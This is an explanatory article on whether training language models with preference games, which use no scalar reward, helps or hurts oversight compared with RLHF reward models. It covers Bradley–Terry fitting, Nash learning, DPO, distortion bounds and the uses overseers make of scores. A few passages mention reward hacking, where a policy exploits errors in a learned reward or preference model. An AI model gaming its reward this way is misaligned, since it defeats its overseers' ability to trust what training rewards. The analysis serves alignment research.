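# Safety implications of training AI models without an explicit scalar reward

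## Preference training with and without a reward number

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not yet answer questions, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this phase, divides it into stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations of good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of its own answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance whether the answer to a math problem matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests.

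Preference tuning exists because nobody can write down a complete rule for good behaviour in open-ended conversation. People are far better at recognising an acceptable answer than at specifying one (Halpern, Micha et al., *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). Preference tuning grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng et al., *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). The original idea was to infer the training goal from comparisons between behaviours, so that engineers did not have to design a numerical reward.

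Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of using such comparisons, learns a scalar reward, which is a single score for a response to a prompt, and then trains the language model to raise that score. A newer family of methods learns only which of two responses wins, without scoring either one, and looks for a model that no other model beats more than half the time. Researchers disagree about whether removing the score helps or hurts the people who oversee an AI system, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the two procedures.

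### Training with a reward model

In this literature a language model is a policy, written π: for each prompt x it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The model that comes out of supervised fine-tuning usually serves as the reference policy, written μ here. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure from that point on:

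1. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to each prompt, and human labellers pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to these choices. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from μ.

The second step needs a link between scores and choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With the sign ≻ for "beats":

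P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. To fit the rewards, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

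A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the winner two points higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points lower. Training therefore moves the scores of wrongly ordered pairs the most.

In the third step the policy maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, μ)

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The reward model is reliable only for responses like those it saw in training, which is one reason for the penalty. Another is that, without it, the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

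π(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy reweights the reference policy, raising or lowering each response's probability according to its reward. If one response scores a point above another and β is 0.1, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Small errors in the reward can therefore cause large shifts in behaviour when β is small.

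The meaning of the fitted score is less obvious when labellers disagree. Halpern and colleagues describe the idealised case of unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. The fitted rewards then rank responses by their average win rate, which is the probability of beating a response drawn at random from the pool that supplied the comparisons. This ordering, which voting theorists call the Borda rule, favours answers that do tolerably well against everything. It also depends on the pool, so adding or removing candidate answers can change which one scores highest.

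Majorities in a population can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of scores can reproduce this pattern, called a preference cycle or Condorcet cycle, because numbers always form a ranking.

### Training with a preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model. This network takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and outputs P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It doesn't give a single response a score. Developers can start from a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then train it on human choices by supervised learning. The only structural requirement is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to one.

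From responses the definition extends to whole policies. Draw a prompt, let each policy answer it, and ask the preference model which answer wins. The average result, P(π ≻ π′), is the win rate of π against π′. Training then has the following target:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

The aim is to find the policy with the highest win rate against whichever opponent does best against it. This is a game in which two players each submit a policy and receive its win rate against the other as their payoff, and the payoffs always add up to one. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies alone. The equilibrium policy of this preference game is called the Nash policy.

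Such a policy exists by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem applies because the win rate is an average over both players' responses, so it is linear in each player's probabilities. Under the theorem, the highest win rate one player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate the other can hold it to. That value must be one half, because the game is symmetric and the two players' win rates sum to one. A Nash policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent, even one built to beat it.

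*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting idea of alignment as non-domination, meaning that no rival systematically beats the trained policy. The policy need not maximise any hidden utility. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this goal. It is the best payoff any opponent can get against the policy, minus the worst payoff the policy itself can get, and it is zero only at equilibrium.

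All these guarantees are relative to the preference model's predictions. If those predictions don't match what people want, people may still prefer another policy to the Nash policy.

### Three groups and three answers

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt, three possible answers and three groups of people. Each group has one firm opinion and is otherwise indifferent. Group 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Group 1 makes up 1/3 − e of the population and each of the others 1/3 + e/2, where e is a small number. Members of an indifferent group choose at random, so the population-wide probabilities are:

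- P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − e/2
- P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = 2/3 + e/4
- P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + e/4

This is a preference cycle. If e = 1/30, the groups are 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. The table below shows the win rates, and its last column gives the average against an opponent drawn evenly from all three answers.

| | against y₁ | against y₂ | against y₃ | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 35% | 67.5% | 50.8% |
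| y₂ | 65% | 50% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| y₃ | 32.5% | 67.5% | 50% | 50.0% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons ranks the responses by the last column, so y₁ comes first. A policy that maximises this reward always outputs y₁, although 65% of people would prefer y₂.

To find the equilibrium, let the policy give the answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Each answer must win exactly half the time against this mixture, since an opponent could otherwise gain by playing the better one. Against the mixture, y₁ loses ground to y₂ at a rate of 1/6 − e/2 and gains ground on y₃ at a rate of 1/6 + e/4. These must cancel, so p₂(1/6 − e/2) = p₃(1/6 + e/4). The same reasoning for y₂ gives p₁(1/6 − e/2) = p₃(1/6 + e/4), and hence p₁ = p₂. Since the three probabilities sum to one, the solution is

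p₁ = 1/3 + e/2, p₂ = 1/3 + e/2, p₃ = 1/3 − e

With e = 1/30, the Nash policy gives answers y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30% of the time. No opponent wins more than 50% of the time against this policy. A policy like this, which gives substantial probability to several answers to one prompt, is called a mixed policy.

The reward maximiser is also more sensitive than the Nash policy to small changes in the population. If e falls from just above zero to just below it, the reward maximiser switches from always outputting y₁ to always outputting y₂, while the Nash policy barely changes. Munos and colleagues give this smoothness and the near-equal treatment of the three groups as reasons to prefer the Nash policy.

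The contrast would be weaker in training, because the example leaves out the KL penalty. The fitted rewards are nearly equal, at about 0.03 for y₁, 0 for y₃ and −0.03 for y₂. With a reference policy that gives each answer one third and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the closed-form optimum chooses y₁ about 45% of the time, y₃ 32% and y₂ 23%. At β = 0.01 it chooses y₁ about 96% of the time, and as the penalty weakens further it approaches always choosing y₁.

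A cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. In another example from the same paper, three people each rank three answers, and each answer beats the next by two votes to one, with the last beating the first. How common such cycles are in real preference data and whether trained neural networks actually mix their answers are separate, empirical questions.

The objectives can diverge even when preferences contain no cycle and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give three answers rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that choose the first answer twice as often as the second. Choosing the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third gives the highest average reward, 0.73. Always choosing the third answer gives only 0.69 but beats that policy in 50 of 99 comparisons, a tiny margin. The restriction looks artificial,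 but a strong KL penalty can restrict a policy in a similar way.

### How training reaches the equilibrium

Real preference games also include a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Each player pays for its own movement, at a price τ:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Because the game penalises distance from μ, however, the equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least half the time only against policies that are no further from μ than it is. A policy that is further away may beat it more often than not.

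Their algorithm for finding the equilibrium is Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. In its simplest form it keeps a table of probabilities, one for each response, and repeats a short cycle with a step size η:

1. Build an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference policy. The blend is geometric: raise the current probability of each response to the power 1 − ητ and the reference probability to the power ητ, multiply the two, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
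2. Compute each response's win rate against this opponent.
3. Form the next policy by multiplying the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η × win rate) and rescaling again.

The last step has the same exponential form as the optimum under a reward model, but a win rate against a changing opponent replaces the fixed reward. After T rounds with a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), so halving τ quadruples the bound.

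Nash-MD's guarantee applies to the latest policy. In older methods such as fictitious play, where each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies, only the average policy approaches equilibrium, and a developer would have to store many past copies of a large model to use it. But the Nash-MD proof assumes the table and exact win rates, and it does not carry over to neural networks.

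For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, the blended opponent writes another, and the preference model returns the probability that the first wins. Training then raises or lowers the likelihood of the first response in proportion to that probability minus one half, less a KL term. Blending whole responses would take too much computation, so Munos and colleagues blend the two models' predictions one token at a time and leave the effect of this shortcut to later work.

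Experiments tested the method on a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 Large model judging the finished systems. The results depended heavily on the weight given to the reference policy in the training opponent. With a weight of 0.125, the trained model beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. With a weight of zero, which is pure self-play, it won 48.9%. With a weight of one, where the opponent is always the original fine-tuned model, it beat that model 94.3% of the time but the RLHF baseline only 14.8% of the time, so learning to beat one fixed opponent prepared it poorly for another.

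*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, still cites the 59.8% figure, but the figure is weak evidence that game-based methods outperform reward-based ones. Munos and colleagues say a fair comparison is difficult because the two systems relied on different learned models, and they did not tune each method's settings.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard iterative versions of Nash learning can explore too little when they must gather their own data. The resulting inefficiency can grow exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. The paper proposes a variant that avoids this growth by exploring deliberately.

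### Three meanings of "reward-free"

People apply the phrase "reward-free" to methods that differ on the points that matter for oversight.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the reward model as a separate network and keeps the reward. It starts from the closed-form optimum above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

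The final term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes their difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(winner | x) / μ(winner | x)) − β · log(π(loser | x) / μ(loser | x)))

Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on a stored set of labelled pairs, without fitting a reward model or sampling from the policy during training. The quantity β · log(π / μ) is the implicit reward. It measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability, and anyone with both models can compute it. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is accurate. DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption as the standard pipeline, so it also cannot represent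 cyclic preferences.

Preference games assume no reward at all, explicit or implicit. They are the main subject below because only they drop the assumption that responses share a common scale. A related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), also works from pairwise preferences without assuming a reward model, but it offers no protection against stronger opponents. Cai and colleagues don't class it as a preference game because it trains against an opponent fixed in advance.

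The remaining usage covers reinforcement learning in which a judge compares responses in pairs and software converts the verdicts into a score for each response. The simplest conversion, a baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), compares every pair of responses to a prompt and uses each response's win rate as its scalar reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm then receives a number, as in the standard pipeline. Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation, which *IRPM* (2026) notes grows with the square of the number of responses.

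NVIDIA's report on its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) details a scheme that needs less compute. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt. Comparing all pairs would take 120 calls to the judge, so the developers arrange the responses in a circle and compare each with the next, which takes only 16. The judge therefore sees each response once in first place and once in second, which helps to offset any bias towards the answer shown first. For each pair, it gives both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and a ranking from 1 to 6 to break ties. A response's base reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons, which is then adjusted for length.

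Training on win-rate rewards can be closer to a preference game than this description suggests. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and measures each against the group's average reward. If every response is compared with every other and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins, that average is exactly one half. GRPO then updates the model using each response's win rate minus one half, as self-play does in a preference game. It may lack other parts of self-play methods, such as the blended opponent that helps successive policies settle at the equilibrium instead of circling it. The Nemotron scheme is less like a preference game because it averages helpfulness ratings instead of counting wins.

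### Where each method is in use

Modern post-training recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). The open model family *Olmo 3* (2025) applies them in that order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports the number of preference pairs for the family's 7-billion-parameter versions as about 200,000 for the model that reasons before answering and about 260,000 for the ordinary instruction-following model.

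Developers also use pairwise judges to train released models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from the same company as Nemotron 3 Nano, returned to comparing all pairs of responses to improve signal quality. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a simpler method for CompassMax-V3-Thinking. When a reference answer exists, a response scores 1 if the judge finds it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise.

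Developers also rely heavily on rewards based on a program's check of the model's output. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes replacing the learned reward model with "a deterministic rule-based verifier", and its models trained on school and competition mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that mathematics and code are the usual domains because their answers can be tested definitively. Programs can also check office work. Nemotron 3 Nano trained on 690 tasks in a simulated workplace with five databases, where the reward depended on whether the databases ended up in the right state.

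For open-ended tasks, some developers have a language model grade each response against written criteria, then combine the grades into a scalar reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer who had correct answers would use them directly instead of a judge. Its examples of tasks without such answers include summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing conflicting values. The choice between a reward model and a preference game arises on tasks like these. A model could go through a preference game at one stage and still be trained on explicit numerical rewards at another, so removing the score from preference tuning would not remove it from training as a whole.

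Preference games are still mostly a research subject, though an active one. Cai and colleagues list more than ten algorithms, many of which aim to make the final policy converge. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the game from two players to many, so that each policy competes against a population of opponents, and reports better results than earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) is an empirical study of one of the older algorithms. Neither Olmo 3 nor Nemotron 3 Nano went through a Nash stage, but companies that keep their training recipes private may use one.

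## The case that dropping the reward number makes training safer

Training uses a reward to make high-scoring responses more likely, and an overseer can look at the scores to see what training encourages. Both uses depend on the scores matching what people want. If they don't match, the policy learns the wrong behavior and the overseer relies on misleading scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen unnoticed because, when people disagree, fitting one reward settles the conflict between their values and hides how it did so. Supporters of preference games would rather train on the win rates themselves than on a number that may misrepresent them.

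### Cycles and rewards

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) make this worry precise in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They require only that a reward score one response higher than another whenever most people prefer it. The size of the gap doesn't matter, and the Bradley–Terry formula need not hold. Assuming that no pair splits people exactly in half, they prove that such a reward exists if and only if majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward because scores always form a ranking. Without a cycle, majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any scores that follow that order work.

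How likely is a cycle? A person can rank three responses in six ways, and a simulation by Liu and colleagues finds that about 6% of all possible mixes of these rankings produce one. The chance grows quickly with the number of responses. Suppose three labellers each rank ten responses at random. The ten responses contain 120 triples, each with a 1-in-18 chance of being cyclic, so such a panel produces between six and seven cyclic triples on average. For n responses, the paper proves that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

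1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds for random rankings and also for a more general assumption, the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from those left, and so on. The proof needs at least three labellers who rank independently and without ties. It also needs the weights to stay between fixed bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest. Under this model the constants depend on the bounds and on the number of labellers.

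Under the Luce model, the chance that a labeller ranks y above y′ is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The preferences of the population that supplies the labellers therefore have no cycles, and a reward represents them perfectly. The cycles appear in the majority votes of a limited panel, and for a fixed list of responses with different weights, they become rarer as the panel grows. The theorem shows that a fixed panel will almost certainly produce a cycle somewhere in a long enough list, though this could be a single cyclic triple among thousands of responses. It doesn't show that the wider public's preferences are cyclic.

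Lasting cycles need groups with different tastes, as in the three-group example of Munos and colleagues. Evidence on how common they are is thin:

- *Human ratings of responses.* *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds four cyclic test sets, of 216 to 363 items each, from a public dataset that rates responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. It compares different pairs on different criteria and keeps the triples that form a cycle, so the cycles are there by construction.
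- *Benchmark metrics.* *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.
- *Choices by language models.* *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that repeated comparisons by a language model can form cycles, and that a mixture of several consistent orderings may explain them. This bears on training that uses a language model as the judge.

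None of these works counts how often human majorities cycle over a language model's responses, and the argument from cycles needs that number.

### What reward learning does with disagreement

Rewards can mislead even when the preferences contain no cycle, because Bradley–Terry fitting follows the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues derive this from the fact that, at the best fit, the average win rate the rewards predict for each response must equal the observed one. The comparison pool affects the rewards only when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because if the model is exactly right, the same rewards satisfy this condition for any pool.

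In the three-group example, adding one paraphrase is enough to change which answer has the highest average win rate. With e = 1/30 and an even pool, y₁ ranks first at 50.8%. If we add a paraphrase of y₁ that people judge exactly as they judge the original, the average for y₁ falls to 50.6%, while y₂, which beats both versions, rises from 49.2% to 53.1% and takes first place, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of copies in a pool depends partly on chance. The Nash policy still gives the two versions of y₁ a total probability of 35%, however it divides this between them. This protection covers only paraphrases that people judge identically, and Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can shift the equilibrium too.

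Munos and colleagues make a broader argument from the same fact. A reward model scores one response at a time, implicitly comparing it with the responses in its training data. A pairwise preference model takes both responses as input, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit it learns the share of people who prefer one to the other, wherever the pair came from. Developers who alternate between training a policy and collecting new comparisons could then keep adding to the same preference model, but would have to relearn a reward model each round. Munos and colleagues concede that a real preference model, trained on limited data, will still be less accurate on the kinds of pairs that are rare in that data.

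The same paper suggests in one sentence that its method could avoid reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The paper's experiments don't test this conjecture. Like a reward model, a pairwise preference model is a learned network with errors, and training against it rewards a policy for exploiting them.

A fitted reward model can give a response a lower score than an alternative even when every labeller prefers that response. This would not happen if each response could have any score, but the model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so adjusting them for one comparison affects the others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies this problem with written principles in place of labellers, where one principle ranks responses by helpfulness and another by lack of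 toxicity. In its constructed cases, the best-fitting reward can give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. The fit favours comparisons that are numerous or between very different responses, while a close pair adds almost nothing to the loss even if its order is wrong. The problem persists with more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters.

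Such a score would seriously mislead an overseer, because it contradicts every principle behind it. How often this happens in deployed reward models is unknown, because the proofs use hand-built examples and a fixed numerical representation of each response. Hollender and Kraiczy also find that linear rewards behave correctly in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly, so better-chosen data might fix the problem without dropping the reward. A pairwise preference model also computes its outputs from shared parameters, and the proofs don't show that it would avoid similar mistakes.

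### How much satisfaction each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, provide the best theoretical support for preference games. In their model each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(s · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))

The number s measures how reliably users choose what they value more. At s = 5, they pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method's policy matches the best permitted policy for every population.

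Some loss is unavoidable, because comparisons don't show how much people care. Let s be 5, and suppose a fifth of users value answer a at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining users value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Then a is worth 0.2 on average and each of the others only 0.08. Yet a wins almost exactly half its comparisons, since the mild preference of the many offsets the strong preference of the few. If each user supplies a single comparison, the data look like coin flips and no method can identify a as the best answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

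D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

D(s) is about 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound, with or without a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, because a Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. A policy with much lower utility than D(s) allows would win less than half the time against that opponent.

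Reward learning has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most D(s) squared, or 6.4 at s = 5. With a limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially in s. The construction behind this result uses three answers, illustrated here at s = 5. Suppose 97% of users value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the other 3% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The comparison pool is almost entirely c, against which b wins 3.6% of the time and a wins 3.2%, so the fitted reward ranks b above a. If the reference policy hardly ever produces c, the KL limit leaves a choice between a and b, and reward training chooses b. But users value a more than six times as much as b on average, and a wins 71% of direct comparisons with b. A preference game uses that direct comparison and chooses a.

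This failure requires a comparison pool very different from the reference policy. In the standard pipeline the two can be close, because both come from the fine-tuned model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward learning can do when the two match. Nash learning's advantage is therefore well established as a worst-case guarantee, but much less so as a prediction about ordinary training runs.

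### Smith consistency and its conditions

Another guarantee is Smith consistency, which means that a method's policy only produces responses from the Smith set. This is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group by a majority. If one response beats all others (a Condorcet winner), the set contains only that response, and if the top responses form a cycle, it contains the whole cycle. Preference games are Smith consistent when the preference model is exact, while reward learning is not always, according to *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which keeps some probability, however small, on every response the reference policy can produce, including those outside the Smith set.

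A learned preference model is never exact, so Shi and colleagues ask which errors the guarantee survives. They describe the errors by a function Ψ, which turns a true preference t into the value that the game uses as its payoff. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game is Smith consistent exactly when two conditions hold:

- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2
- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t

The first condition means that the model must predict that a losing response loses. The second is antisymmetry, which, for a model that outputs 1/2 when comparing a response with itself, means that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one. Both conditions can hold even if the predicted strength of a preference is badly wrong. A model that turns every 55% majority into 90% still meets them, as long as it also turns 45% into 10%.

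Without antisymmetry, a model can predict the majority preference correctly for every pair of answers and still produce a bad policy. Suppose three answers form a cycle, each beating the next 60% to 40%, and a fourth loses to each of them 49% to 51%. The model outputs 55% for each win within the cycle and 35% for each loss, which add up to 90% instead of 100%, and 48% for the fourth answer against each of the others. Against an even mix of the three cyclic answers, each of those answers averages 46.7% and the fourth averages 48%. The equilibrium policy for the player being trained is to give the fourth answer every time, although a majority prefers each of the other three to it.

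Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee antisymmetry, including the one used by Munos and colleagues, whose theory assumes it. A language model that favours whichever answer it reads first would violate this condition. Developers can restore it by running the model on both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the computation per comparison. Averaging does not help if the model misjudges which answer the majority prefers.

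### When the majority prefers a harmful answer

Critics can accept all these theorems and still object that an answer can win votes without being safe. A majority may prefer an answer that flatters them or harms people who had no vote, and labellers may fail to notice the harm. If such an answer beats every alternative, it is the Condorcet winner, and Smith consistency guarantees that a preference game without a KL penalty trains the policy to give it every time.

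Even a thin majority can have this effect. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an answer beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote and receives all the probability. This also means that a Nash policy doesn't always shift smoothly as opinion shifts. The smooth change in the three-group example depends on the cycle. With only two answers, when support for one falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the Nash policy switches completely to the other, as a reward maximiser would. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual for both.

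Reward learning can even protect a minority better. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival with 51% of the vote, so the Nash policy always gives A, which 49% of people rank last. If each answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the average win rates are 50.7% for A and 66.3% for B, so a reward maximiser gives B, which nobody ranks last. Supporters of preference games can reply that this protection is accidental, because the reward maximiser also gives A if C is removed from the pool. Both methods learn from the same votes, and an answer that wins nearly every comparison will also earn a high reward.

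The welfare guarantee doesn't resolve the objection either, because it concerns average utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0 stands for a disaster and 1 for a good answer, a policy with a distortion of 2.5 could still produce a disaster 60% of the time. A Nash policy would not do this if people reliably voted against disasters, but then the safety would come from the votes, and the guarantee would add little.

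Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee also does not extend to groups within the population. They took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person, and measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Nash learning raised average welfare in the population but lowered it for several groups. Its distortion averaged 1.28 in the worst-off group, compared with 1.12 for the untrained reference policy, which served the coffees at random. A variant that plays the game for all the groups at once and serves different people differently reduced this to 1.08.

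In a second study, a language model playing different personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Nash learning did better than the untrained policy in the worst-off group (1.36 against 1.74, where lower is better), partly because the untrained policy gave one of two factually wrong answers a third of the time. The studies show that a population-wide vote can leave some groups worse off, but neither involved dangerous requests, so they don't show how often a majority would choose a harmful answer.

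## The case that overseers lose a tool they use

Training with either a reward model or a preference game can end up favouring a harmful answer, and overseers need to notice when it does. In the standard pipeline, they can put any response into the reward model and read off a score. The objection to preference games is that overseers lose this tool, whatever the theoretical merits of the equilibrium.

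Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calls the reward model "the most safety-critical component of the alignment pipeline", because a policy trained on wrong preferences inherits and often amplifies them. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed keeping the goal in a separate component. Their paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, separates learning what to do from learning how to do it. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-based training, makes the same distinction and adds that developers can reuse a trained reward model across tasks.

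Developers can keep this separation without a scalar score. A pairwise preference model is also a separate network, which they can test before training a policy and replace if it proves faulty. DPO never trains a separate network for the goal, so it gives up more of the separation, as do schemes in which a policy judges its own answers. A preference game has a narrower effect, removing the ability to give a single response a numerical score.

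### Six uses of a score

The table below lists six things an overseer can do with such a number and the nearest equivalent with a pairwise model.

| Task | With a reward model | With a pairwise preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Plot progress during training | average score on fixed prompts | win rate against a frozen opponent |
| Sort transcripts | sort by score | sort by win rate against a reference answer to each prompt |
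| Flag outliers | look for scores far outside the usual range | look for win rates close to 0% or 100% |
| Compare an ensemble | check whether the models agree on one response's lead over another | check whether the models agree on a pair's win probability |
| Reject bad responses | set a minimum score | set a minimum win rate against a safe answer |
| Pick the best of N samples | compute N scores | make between N − 1 and N(N − 1)/2 comparisons |

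Auditors can also trace the number back through the network that produced it, and developers can subtract safety penalties from it.

Scores make transcripts much easier to sort. An overseer with 100,000 transcripts can score each one once and read the thousand with the lowest scores. A pairwise model can't rank answers to different prompts, so the overseer first needs a reference answer for each prompt. Even within one prompt, direct comparisons may not produce a sorted order if the preferences form a cycle.

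Scores help with sorting in practice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. Human annotators had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers used each of six reward models to select the 30% of responses it scored highest. The average human rating of the selected responses was between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

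A score far above the usual range can mean that the policy has found an error in the reward model. Such outliers are hard to see in win rates, which flatten at the extremes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a five-point lead in score gives a win rate of 99.3%, and a ten-point lead gives 99.995%. An overseer can recover the difference in scores by converting probabilities to log-odds, but many pairwise judges output only a verdict, not a probability.

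Developers can train an ensemble of models on the same data from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Pairwise models have an advantage here because they share a scale on which 50% always means a tie. Reward models trained on comparisons may have different zero points, so their raw scores can disagree even when they rank all responses identically. However, disagreement between pairwise models is about a pair of responses and doesn't show which of the two is unfamiliar.

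### Why a self-play win rate cannot show progress

A developer who wants to plot progress in self-play might try the policy's average win rate, but a policy that plays against itself always wins exactly half the time:

P(π ≻ π) = 1/2

The game is symmetric, so this holds whether the policy has improved, stayed the same or collapsed into gibberish.

Win rates estimated in practice also average one half. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) tests one setting in which the algorithm compares two responses to a prompt and counts each as a tie with itself. If the better response beats the other with probability p, its estimated win rate is (1/2 + p)/2 and the other's is (3/2 − p)/2. The average of the two is one half for any p.

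Comparing each version of the policy with the previous one gives more information, but repeated wins may not mean overall improvement. If preferences are cyclic, every version can beat the one before it and the latest can still lose to the first.

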